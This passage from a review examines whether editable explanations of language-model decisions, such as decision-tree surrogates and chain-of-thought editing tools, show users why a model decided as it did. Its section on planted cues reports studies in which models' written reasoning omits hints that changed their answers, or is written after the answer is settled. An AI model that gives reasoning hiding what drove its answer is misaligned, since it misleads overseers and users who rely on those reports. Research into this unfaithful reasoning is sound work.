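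Three experts also tried to correct 100 of IDEA's wrong decisions by removing factors or adding missing ones, and their edits corrected 38. When the researchers gave equivalent feedback in words to a language model that reasoned step by step, it got 12 of the same cases right. But because IDEA had got every case wrong and there were only two possible outcomes, any edit that reversed a decision also corrected it. The researchers don't report how many correct decisions the same edits would have reversed.

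Some errors also cannot be corrected by changing the weights. In one case, a small language model answered that an executive had evaluated a proposal thoroughly, when the executive had dismissed it without reviewing the data. Changing how much thorough evaluation counts would not correct that answer. Such misreadings caused 58% of the errors that He and colleagues examined for their smallest model and 32% for their largest. With SemTree, a reviewer could correct the misreading itself.

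### Trees that run without the language model

If the inputs are already numbers or categories, a language model can help build the tree and is not needed afterwards. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Prompts to Trees* for tasks with only a few labelled examples. They give a language model the names of the features and ask for simple rules, such as "age at least 20", each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. A program then arranges the rules into a tree. At each point, it takes the unused rules with the highest confidence and picks the one that best separates the labelled examples. The language model then reviews each path and can replace the decision at the end of it if its confidence in a different decision is high enough.

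People can read the finished tree in full, but it doesn't show how the language model would have decided the same cases, because the program never asks the model to decide them. The tree contains general knowledge that the model associates with the feature names. Qiu and colleagues found that language models classified tabular cases much less accurately when the researchers hid those names. A bank could use this method to draft a lending policy, but the draft may include stereotypes along with useful knowledge. The language model can also override the bank's few real examples during the final review.

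In *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026) build a tree from the decisions a language model makes while supervising a simulated warehouse robot. Every two seconds, a program summarises the robot's situation, including how long it has been stopped and what is blocking its route. If a trusted rule in the tree covers the situation, that rule determines the action, such as waiting, planning a new route or calling a human. Otherwise the language model chooses the action, and its answer becomes a new rule. A rule counts as trusted once the language model has given the same answer in two separate runs. If a later answer contradicts a rule, the program adds a test that distinguishes the two situations.

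After training three such trees on 200 layouts, the researchers ran them without the language model on 20 new layouts where the robot would otherwise get stuck. The trees handled 18, 19 and 18 correctly. Hand-written rules handled 18, and the language model, consulted every time, averaged 16.3. On 100 further layouts, the trees handled 96, 92 and 96 correctly and the hand-written rules 95. Because the trees outperformed the language model, they can't have matched all of its decisions, but the researchers weren't trying to make them match.

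The trees improved partly because the program tested rules after each run by repeating the simulation with one action removed and checking whether the robot did worse. One early rule made the robot wait whenever a pedestrian was in its way. Waiting seemed to work because the pedestrian usually moved on, but the repeated simulations showed that the robot would often have arrived sooner without stopping. The program retired the rule in all three training runs. But in a separate experiment with repeated layouts, the language model sometimes added a retired rule back to the tree, even though its instructions included the rule's poor record.

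### Recovering a rule from a language model's internal states

A company that filters spam or abusive comments with a language model may want to know what rule the model follows. It could distil the model into a simpler surrogate, such as a tree that tests for particular words, but the model may respond to meanings that no single word expresses. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's internal states as the surrogate's inputs.

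Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers for every word or part of a word in a text. A tool called the Jacobian lens converts each list into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. The scores show, roughly, which words the list pushes the model towards producing. J-Miner takes the three highest-scoring words at each position in a range of layers and uses them to define yes/no variables. For example, the variable *bad* is 1 if "bad" appears anywhere among those words and 0 otherwise. J-Miner leaves out words that name the possible decisions, such as "spam" or "toxic".

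To select variables, the program compares how often each one is active in the two classes that the model assigns:

$$\Delta(v)=\bigl|\Pr(v=1\mid\text{model says yes})-\Pr(v=1\mid\text{model says no})\bigr|$$

If *hate* is active in 80% of the comments that the model labels as toxic and 20% of the others, Δ is 0.6. Predicting "toxic" whenever *hate* is active would match the model on 80% of each class. The program keeps the variables with the largest gaps and fits either a logical rule with at most five conditions or a scorecard to the model's decisions. The scorecard adds a weight for each active variable to a constant and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero.

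The researchers tested scorecards on six tasks with two possible outcomes, including detecting spam, toxicity and sarcasm. With one variable, a scorecard matched the model's decisions 76.7% of the time on average. With 16 variables, the average was 88.8%, ranging from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam. Scorecards that used 16 words from the text averaged 71.7%. Always giving the more common decision would have matched the model in 50% to 57% of cases, so base rates alone can't explain these scores.

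The scorecards were worse at reproducing the model's mistakes. In 281 test cases where the model was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers also refitted the weights to the correct answers, keeping the same variables. Average fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7%, and the scorecards still reproduced 63.7% of the mistakes. The weights therefore reflect little that is specific to how the model decides.

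The variables' names can mislead too. The text contained the word a variable was named after only about 10% of the time that the variable was active. In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable *amazing* became active at "soooo" and counted towards a positive verdict, though *bad* and *worse* outweighed it. A user might delete *amazing* from the scorecard as an obvious error, even though it was picking up something more like emphasis.

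Some evidence suggests that the variables matter to the model's decisions. Gao, Huang and colleagues deleted the words in each text where the most heavily weighted active variable appeared. This moved the model's score in the predicted direction about 12 percentage points more often than deleting the same number of random words. But deleting words can switch several variables at once, so the test doesn't isolate any one variable's effect. The researchers did not try editing the rules. An edited scorecard could replace the original model, but even the unedited scorecard would decide about one case in nine differently from the model.

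### Higher fidelity from less accurate evidence

Running a J-Miner scorecard normally requires running the original model to get its internal states. To avoid this, Gao, Huang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, a *text reader*, to predict the 16 variables directly from the text. They left each scorecard's variables and weights unchanged. They also trained a second version of the reader to predict both the variables and the original model's decisions, though the scorecard still made the final decision.

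| Source of the 16 variables | Fidelity to the original model | Match to the original variables (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| The original model's internal states | 88.8% | exact |
| Reader trained on the variables | 91.1% | 0.686 |
| Reader trained on the variables and decisions | 93.3% | 0.655 |

The scorecard agreed with the model more often when it used the readers' imperfect predictions than when it used the real internal states. Training a reader on the decisions raised fidelity further but made its predictions of the variables worse. That reader predicted all 16 variables correctly for 17% of the texts and got an average of 4.2 wrong per text.

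An invented scorecard shows how this can happen. Its constant is 0.5, and its weights are −2 for *bad*, −1.5 for *worse* and 1 for *amazing*. If *bad* and *amazing* are active, the total is −0.5 and the verdict is negative. A reader that reports *bad* and *worse* instead is wrong about two of the three variables, but the total becomes −3, so the verdict stays the same and looks more certain. If the original model's verdict had been negative and the scorecard's total slightly above zero, the same kind of error would have made the scorecard agree with the model.

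When the second reader's errors changed a scorecard's total, they moved it towards the original model's verdict 91% of the time. They corrected the scorecard's disagreements with the model in 8.3% of the test cases and introduced new ones in 3.9%. The effect was largest for sarcasm, where fidelity rose from 75.0% to 89.3% although the match to the original variables was only 0.363. The reader had apparently learned to recognise the likely verdict and report variables that supported it.

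For the sentence about *Twilight*, the first reader dropped *amazing* and added seven negative variables that were not active in the original model. The scorecard still reached the same verdict as the model, and a user could check every step of its arithmetic. But a user who tried to correct the model by adjusting the weights of those seven variables would be responding to evidence that the reader had supplied.

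## Does editing a language model's written reasoning change its answer?

When a reviewer corrects an answer in SemTree, a program runs the tree again with the new answer. No program does this for a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Suppose a bank's language model writes that an applicant's debt of 25 is over the limit of 20, and then denies the loan. The officer can change the limit in that sentence to 30 and return the text to the model. The decision may then change, because a language model writes its text in small pieces and uses everything written so far as input for the next one.

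### Trees and graphs that users can edit

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a program called Hippo. It displays the chain of thought of DeepSeek-R1, a *reasoning model* trained to write at length before it answers. Another language model, GPT-4o, divides the text into short passages, arranges them by topic in a tree, and picks out passages where the user could supply missing information. The user can add, edit or delete passages, or have Hippo regenerate them.

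One participant's edit in their study went as follows:

1. The participant asked whether to confront a friend who kept eating their food and using their things without asking.
2. Hippo paused at a passage that called for more information, and the participant typed that the friend tended to "gaslight a little".
3. The program added this remark to the reasoning. It sent DeepSeek-R1 the question, followed by the whole edited text between the markers that enclose the model's thinking.
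4. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a new answer, which included advice on what to do if the friend gaslights or deflects.

The remark clearly influenced the answer. It might have had the same effect in an ordinary follow-up message, but the study did not include that comparison.

Each of the 16 participants used Hippo for one dilemma and an editable plain-text version of the reasoning for another, then rated both on seven-point scales. On average, they rated Hippo higher than plain text for control (5.75 against 4.19) and for making sense of the reasoning (6.44 against 5.19). They were also more confident in their own decisions with Hippo (6.06 against 5.06), but their satisfaction with the response did not differ significantly. Pang and colleagues compared nine ratings, and only the differences in control and sense-making would remain significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons. The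 dilemmas had no agreed right answers, so nobody can tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

Participants rarely edited anything unless Hippo prompted them with a question. With plain text, only four typed in their own experiences or opinions. One explained, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start."

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) draws each step of the model's reasoning as a node in a graph and lets the user flag, prune or graft steps. *Flagging* marks a step as wrong but leaves it in place. *Pruning* deletes a step and everything that follows from it. *Grafting* adds the user's own step after a chosen one. After a graft, the program joins the unflagged steps up to that point, adds the new step, and prompts the model to continue.

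Their example is a problem about a farmer who has 15 cows and 23 chickens, sells 6 cows and buys 8 chickens. The model correctly counted 98 legs in its seventh step, then added two for the farmer and answered 100. The user pruned the step about the farmer and ended the session. This changed the displayed answer to 98, the last remaining result, without the model producing a new answer.

Pather and colleagues tested Vis-CoT with 24 participants, using Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model. Users of the control version could read the reasoning, but their only options were to accept the answer or regenerate everything.

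| Task | Accuracy with read-only reasoning | Accuracy with Vis-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| Yes/no questions that need several facts | 79.5% | 94.1% |
| Planning problems | 68.0% | 92.0% |

The average trust rating also rose, from 2.8 to 4.6 out of 5. But the participants had backgrounds in computing and could probably solve many of the problems themselves. Someone who knows the answer is 98 can edit the reasoning until it ends in 98. The study had no group that worked without the model, so the gains could come largely from the users' own knowledge. Pather and colleagues also report no significance tests and don't state how many problems each person solved, so these figures are weak evidence.

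### Finding the step that needs editing

Users have to find a faulty step before they can repair it, and a reasoning model may write more than a hundred steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that helps users trace errors but doesn't let them edit the reasoning. It treats each sentence as a step and uses a language model to work out which earlier steps each one relies on. It then checks factual claims against web searches and translates inferences into formal logic so that a solver can test them. The display marks suspected errors in red and draws arcs from each one to the later steps that depend on it.

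In one session, a mathematics student followed a red path back from a wrong final answer to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. The path shows how the sentences depend on each other logically, but a second model infers it from the text, so the path doesn't establish what happened inside the first model.

The developers tested ReasonDiag on 13 chains of thought with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, it found 80% of the errors human annotators had marked, while GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%. But only 31% of the sentences ReasonDiag flagged were errors, compared with 43% for GPT-5. Nearly half of ReasonDiag's false alarms came from a mistaken flag on an early step, which made later steps look wrong too. Sixteen people who tried the program rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but they had no other version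 to compare it with.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 125 students to one of four formats: plain text, highlighted text shown one step at a time, lines of pseudo-code, or a graph. Each student judged whether ten solutions to grade-school problems were correct and tried to identify the faulty step in the wrong ones.

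| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students could step through the reasoning in the interactive formats but could not change it. All three formats led to significantly higher accuracy than plain text on both measures, but the differences in time between individual formats were not significant. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. This makes the figures for locating the faulty step more informative. The interactive formats also added summaries and coloured variables, so the improvement may not come from interactivity.

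A user who finds the right step may still be unable to edit it. According to ReasonDiag's developers, in March 2026 OpenAI and Google provided only summaries of their models' reasoning, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral provided the full text. Editing a summary doesn't change the reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, that the programming interfaces of proprietary frontier models don't let developers insert edited reasoning. Hippo's method can therefore be used mainly on models whose weights are public.

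### Control is not explanation

Suppose the model approves the loan after the officer changes the debt limit in its written reasoning to 30. This shows that the officer can control the next answer, but not that the original sentence about debt caused the original denial.

To see the difference, let A(q, r) be the model's answer to question q when its input also contains reasoning r. If r′ is the edited reasoning, a successful edit shows that

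$$A(q,r')\neq A(q,r)$$

To find out whether the original reasoning made a difference, the bank should also run the model with no reasoning at all, which gives A(q, ∅). If the model would have denied the loan because of the applicant's postcode anyway, the three results could be:

$$A(q,\varnothing)=\text{deny},\qquad A(q,r)=\text{deny},\qquad A(q,r')=\text{approve}$$

Here the edited text overrides the influence of the postcode, but the original text was not needed for the denial.

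The postcode could also affect the decision through the written reasoning, as it could through the answers of SemTree's judge. If the postcode led the model to write that the debt was too high, removing that sentence might change the decision, but the explanation would still omit the postcode.

The same distinction applies when people edit a description of the model's internal state instead of its written reasoning. In *VERS* (2026), one program describes the state in words at the end of a paragraph. The researchers edit the description, and another program converts both versions back into numbers. They add a small multiple of the difference to the model's state, and the model continues writing. An edit that added doubt raised the share of next paragraphs that opened with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. A random change of the same size lowered it to 6.5%, so the edit's content mattered. But adding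 doubt could have this effect even if the original description of the state was wrong.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can test whether written reasoning omits a cause of the model's answer by adding a cause deliberately. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues put biasing cues into prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers to example questions. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them.

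In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models, which write more reasoning before they answer. They put six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier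 answer, and 53.9% of those in which the user suggested an answer.

These percentages also depend on the method used to identify acknowledgments. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. In a separate keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information in their answers, though a short answer may just leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will miss many of the hints that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

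An officer using Hippo could edit every sentence about debt without discovering that the postcode affected the decision. Planting a cue reveals only the influences that researchers think to test, but a bank could at least submit the same application with different postcodes to see whether the decision changes.

### Damaging the reasoning

Another approach is to remove or falsify part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tried this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.

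In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model's original reasoning multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in that reasoning, the model calculated 6% and changed its answer to 4.67%, which was closer to 6% than some of the other options.

The effect varied greatly between tasks. The last two columns below show roughly what share of shortened or falsified versions led to a different answer.

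| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by shortening | Changed by mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the easier science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer whatever the written reasoning contained. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the reasoning with dots or added a mistake that implied the opposite answer, and also found that models often wrote their reasoning after the answer was effectively settled.

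But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the damaged step was irrelevant. The experiments in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) altered one step at a time, and the models could often recover the answer from other steps that repeated the altered step's content. Such repetition can also keep a user's edit from changing the answer. If the officer corrects the debt limit in one passage, but three later passages still include the conclusion that the debt is too high, the model may rely on those instead. Hippo sends back the whole edited tree, including such passages. Vis-CoT's graft removes them, which probably makes the edit more likely to change the answer.

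The position of the final answer can also distort the results. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave small models worked mathematics solutions that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia falsified the last third of each solution, the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters fell by 76 percentage points. When the answer line was removed beforehand, accuracy fell by only 4 points. The larger drop was therefore mostly due to the model copying the stated answer.

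Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. Several models with about 7 billion parameters almost never answered correctly. One with 14 billion followed the wrong answer 30% of the time, and one with 32 billion did so only about 1% of the time. If a loan officer using a small model corrects the debt limit but leaves "so deny the loan" at the end, the model may deny the loan again. Changing only the last line may not change a larger model's decision.

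The location of an edit matters in longer reasoning too. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three models after every sentence and measured the models' confidence in an answer. They kept only cases where the models needed the reasoning to answer well. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and stayed high afterwards. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the text in Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. The models often kept writing doubts and rechecks after that point, but these had little effect on the answer.

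The researchers then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics:

| Share of numbers altered | Same answer after changes before the jump | Same answer after changes after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven. When Scalena and colleagues altered the later part, the model could still see the unaltered earlier part, but when they altered the earlier part, they removed everything after it. Even so, a user who wants to change the answer will probably have more success editing an early step and discarding what follows than correcting a late recheck.

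These experiments would all be harder to interpret if models recognised the changes and treated the text as someone else's. Napa and colleagues tested this on four reasoning models with public weights, after warning them that their reasoning might have been altered. The models detected changes only slightly more often than chance, and the difference was often not significant, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. They were good at locating a change only when it was an inserted sentence unrelated to the problem. Stronger proprietary models might do better, but developers can't run the experiment on them without a way to insert edited reasoning.

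### When the model needs the written steps

Defenders of written reasoning can reply that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without it. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text it writes. If a problem needs a longer sequence of calculations, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the text part of the computation. Garcia cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that written steps increase what such models can compute in principle, but notes that it doesn't establish whether models use the text this way.

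The experiments give this argument considerable support. Reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, where it improved accuracy most. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy did not rise above its level without reasoning, so the benefit came from the text's content and not just its length. Altering a fifth of the numbers before the jump in confidence changed gpt-oss-20b's answer in 39% of runs. Garcia tested 60 artificial problems where the reasoning never stated the final answer. Falsifying the first third of the reasoning, which contained the quantities that later steps used, lowered accuracy by 77 percentage points.

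Developers can also make a model rely more on its written reasoning by dividing the task into smaller questions. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), the model answered such questions before the main one. Adding errors to this kind of reasoning changed the answer much more often than adding errors to an ordinary chain of thought. An editable explanation built from such questions should therefore give the user more control over the answer.

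But the argument applies only to calculations that the model can't do without writing. Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models relied less on their written reasoning on most of the tasks they studied, so a later model may not need to write out a problem that an earlier one did. The argument also doesn't rule out influences that the text omits. A model can use its written steps to solve a hard problem and still choose between two plausible answers based on a hint it doesn't mention.

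The argument offers little reassurance about the loan decision, because a model can easily compare an income with 40 and a debt with 20 without writing anything down. The sentence about debt could have led to the denial, or the model could have added it after the postcode had already settled the decision.

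## Do people understand and correct a model better when they can edit its explanation?

A loan officer who can edit a model's explanation may still misunderstand the model, or may make an edit that worsens its decisions. Researchers have tested for both problems by asking people to predict a model's decisions and by measuring the model's accuracy after people edit its explanation. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses *utility* to mean how well an explanation helps people achieve such goals, and treats it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

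### Predicting the model's decisions

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 students from 18 subjects, divided into three groups. Fifteen students could only read a decision tree distilled from a trained network. Fourteen wrote and edited a tree themselves, and the program turned it into a network. The other 14 could also ask CoExplain to improve their tree's thresholds or structure. Every student worked on three tasks, predicting whether a person's income, a house's price or a patient's risk of heart disease was high or low.

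The researchers measured understanding by *forward simulation*, in which a person predicts what the model will decide on a new case. For each of 20 cases per task, the students predicted the model's decision first without the tree and then with it on the screen. They then saw the model's decision and the right answer. Students allowed to edit could revise their trees along the way. The table gives the share of the model's decisions that each group predicted correctly.

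| Task | Tree on screen? | Read-only | Editable | Editable with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Income | Yes | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House prices | No | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| House prices | Yes | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | No | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Heart disease | Yes | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

Both groups that could edit did significantly better than the read-only group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. They also felt they understood the model's decisions better, rating their understanding on a scale from −3 to 3 at 1.69 without AI help and 1.36 with it, compared with 0.31 for the read-only group.

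However, the students who edited were predicting a model they had partly written. One said, "I know the rule well because I created it." Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the *generation effect*, a psychological finding that people learn material better when they produce it than when they read it. That may be right, but people would also find it easier to predict a model containing their own rules even if editing taught them nothing. The loan officer, by contrast, needs to understand a network that somebody else trained.

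The models also differed in how well they matched what the students already knew. Before each task, the researchers gave every student a guideline, a small decision tree that served as background knowledge. To make the guideline disagree with the read-only group's network, they split each data set in two, distilled the guideline from one part and trained the network on the other. They split the income and heart disease data by gender and the house price data by the age of the house. Students who could edit their model could build the guideline into it, and most stayed close to it. Their trees were an average of 3.1 edits away from the guideline without AI help and 6.6 with AI help, while the read-only tree was 13.7 edits away. Someone who ignored the tree on the screen and followed the guideline would therefore have predicted the edited models fairly well and the read-only model badly.

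The house-price results suggest that some students may have answered with what they thought the price should be, although the instructions asked for the model's prediction. The read-only group correctly predicted only 61.9% of the network's decisions, even with the tree in front of them. If that tree matched its network as closely as the study's distilled trees usually did, a student who traced each case through it would have been right nearly every time. One student in this group complained that part of the tree made no sense because extra bedrooms lowered the predicted price. If students did answer with their own judgment, their low scores partly reflect disagreement with the model rather than a failure to understand it.

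A fairer experiment would pair each editor with a reader who sees the editor's finished tree. Both would predict the same model's decisions using the same explanation, so a difference in their scores would show the effect of editing.

There is also some doubt about how the groups were formed. Chen and colleagues report assigning participants at random, but they also report analysing forward-simulation results from their earlier study of 14 students together with those of the main study. They use the labels E1 to E14 for both those students and the group that edited without AI help. If these are the same people, they took part before the researchers had designed CoExplain, and they had to think aloud as they edited, which might itself have improved their understanding.

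### Accuracy after editing

Students predicted the edited models better, but on the data that the original network came from, those models were much less accurate.

| | Read-only | Editable | Editable with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the network's original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Average number of edits made | none | 14.1 | 9.0 |
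| Average editing time | none | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

On the original kind of data, accuracy was 19 percentage points lower when students edited without help, and CoExplain's suggestions recovered about half of that. The students wrote their own rules, using the guideline as a starting point, and the program built a network from those rules, so the gap doesn't show that they damaged a good model. The 59.8% is the accuracy of trees that students wrote in a few minutes, mostly by following a guideline from different data. Nobody in the study opened a trained network's tree and corrected it, as the loan officer would.

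The gain on the guideline's data was 22 points without AI help and 26 with it, but this is uncertain because the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant and varied greatly between tasks. The comparison was also uneven, because the read-only network had never been trained on this kind of data, while the other students had a rule distilled from it.

Chen and colleagues designed the guideline to represent partial, textbook-like knowledge, and the network's data to represent cases from real practice. By this description, the edited models did better on textbook cases and worse on cases a practitioner would meet. A bank might still want this trade-off if it has just changed its lending policy and its old records no longer resemble its future applicants.

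The tree might also have misled students who could edit it, since CoExplain shows a surrogate after it trains the network. Chen and colleagues checked whether edits turned out worse when the tree's fidelity was lower. They found no clear effect on the model's accuracy or on how far the tree ended up from either set of rules, except that accuracy on house prices fell as fidelity rose. They suggest that users may have been less engaged when editing a larger tree. But average fidelity was between 96.5% and 97.5% on all three tasks, so the study can't show what happens when a surrogate agrees with its model only 80% of the time. They propose testing this by pruning the trees heavily.

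### Editing compared with labelling

People can improve a model by labelling more cases for it to learn from instead of editing its rules. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation on the heart-disease task, which had 460 cases. They trained the original network further on growing numbers of cases, using labels from the guideline tree in place of a person's. The network matched the average result of the students who used CoExplain after training on 148 labelled cases. Earlier research estimated that each label takes 6.6 seconds, so labelling these cases would take a person about 16.3 minutes, compared with 3.4 minutes of editing.

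The comparison favours editing in several ways. The students could read the guideline they were trying to match, while the network had to infer it from examples. The editing time excludes the time students spent reading the guideline. CoExplain also used labelled data to improve the students' trees, but the comparison doesn't count the work of labelling that data. A bank with thousands of repayment records would also not have to pay for each label. The simulation is more relevant to a bank with a new policy that its staff can state as a rule but that no past decisions reflect.

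Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) compared editing with labelling in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. *Explanatory debugging* is their name for a cycle in which a program explains its predictions and the user corrects the explanation. They gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes each to teach EluciDebug, a program with adjustable word weights, to tell messages about hockey from messages about baseball. The program started with ten labelled messages, and participants could label up to 1,185 more. In one group, 37 participants could only label messages. The other 40 could also see which words the program used, add or remove words, and change how much each word counted.

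EluciDebug uses a *naive Bayes* classifier, which estimates how likely each word is to appear in each folder. If word n appears F_nc times in the messages labelled as belonging to folder c, the estimate is

$$\Pr(n\mid c)=\frac{p_{nc}+F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc}+\sum_x F_{xc}}$$

where the sums cover all the words the program uses and each p normally equals 1. When a user raises a word's importance, the program raises p_nc, which has the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences of the word. Suppose the program uses ten words that appear 90 times in total in the hockey messages, and "puck" accounts for three of those. Its probability is (1 + 3)/(10 + 90), or 0.04. If the user raises p for "puck" to 21, the probability becomes (21 + 3)/(30 + 90), or 0.20.

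This edit would have less effect as the user labelled more messages. With ten times as many occurrences of every word, the probability would fall to (21 + 30)/(30 + 900), or about 0.05. EluciDebug prevents this by increasing the p values in proportion to the counts, which keeps the probability at 0.20. Without some such adjustment, the program would not follow its designers' principle of always honouring feedback.

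| | Labelling only | Explanations and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 score with the program's own word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of understanding, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The editing group produced better classifiers with far fewer labels. On average, they added about 35 words, removed eight and changed the importance of 18. Each of their actions raised the F1 score about twice as much as an action by the other group.

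After the experiment, the researchers rebuilt the classifiers using every word in the messages that each person had labelled, and the labelling group did better (third row of the table). This comparison ignored the edits, so it mainly shows that 182 labels are better than 47. But the labelling group's 0.94 is also higher than the 0.85 that the other group achieved by editing. Labels remain useful when developers replace the classifier with a better one, while edits to one classifier's word list may not carry over. Offering the editing tools also seems to have discouraged labelling, since three people in the editing group labelled nothing.

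The test of understanding asked how a classifier would sort new messages about swimming and tennis, and why. Participants had not edited this classifier, so the test avoided the main problem with CoExplain's forward simulation. The editing group scored 52% higher than the labelling group, but only the editing group could consult a list of the classifier's important words during the test. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to the topic, where the editing group averaged 6.8 out of 8 and the labelling group 2.8. The list could have supplied many of those answers. Both groups did badly on questions about the number of messages in each folder, which also affects the predictions, with averages of 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8.

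The labelling group had neither explanations nor editing tools, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. Zhou and colleagues' study of interactive reasoning formats suggests that better presentation can help people find errors even when they can't edit anything.

The review *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) lists a later study, AIMEE, in which Piorkowski, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2023) explored how rules help AI developers explain and edit models. Daly and Alkan, who worked on the overlay and on FROTE, were among its authors. Developers know much more about models than most loan officers do, so success with developers would not show whether loan officers could use such a tool.

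### Warnings and previews

People who can edit a model still need to know when it is likely to be wrong and what an edit will do. Lee and Teo, in *RuleEdit* (2026), built a program that gives both kinds of information to clinicians assessing stroke patients from videos. In each video, the patient raises a hand to the mouth, as if drinking. A neural network grades how fully the patient completes the movement and how much they compensate for weakness, for example by leaning forward. The program also has three rules for each type of grade. Each rule compares one measurement of the movement with two thresholds and gives its own probabilities for the grades 0, 1 and 2.

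Editing a rule never changes the network. The program averages the network's probabilities with those of the three rules:

$$P(k)=\tfrac14\bigl(P_{\text{network}}(k)+P_{\text{rule 1}}(k)+P_{\text{rule 2}}(k)+P_{\text{rule 3}}(k)\bigr)$$

Suppose the network gives grade 2 a probability of 0.6 and grade 1 a probability of 0.4, while each of the three rules gives grade 2 a probability of 0.3 and grade 1 a probability of 0.7. The average of the four is 0.375 for grade 2 and 0.625 for grade 1, so the final grade is 1 instead of the network's 2. If a clinician then moves one rule's threshold so that it gives grade 2 a probability of 0.9, the average for grade 2 rises to 0.525 and the final grade becomes 2.

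In the first part of their study, Lee and Teo tested the rules only as a source of warnings. The 21 participants were nine therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation and 12 other health professionals and students. They first assessed a video without help, then saw the network's answer, its confidence and the features that most influenced that answer, and made a final decision. In one condition, the program also warned them when the rules gave a different answer from the network. Each condition had 14 decisions, and the researchers chose the cases so that the network was wrong on four.

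| | No warnings | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before seeing the network's answer | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Final accuracy | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct network answers accepted | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Wrong network answers accepted | 58.4% | 37.9% |

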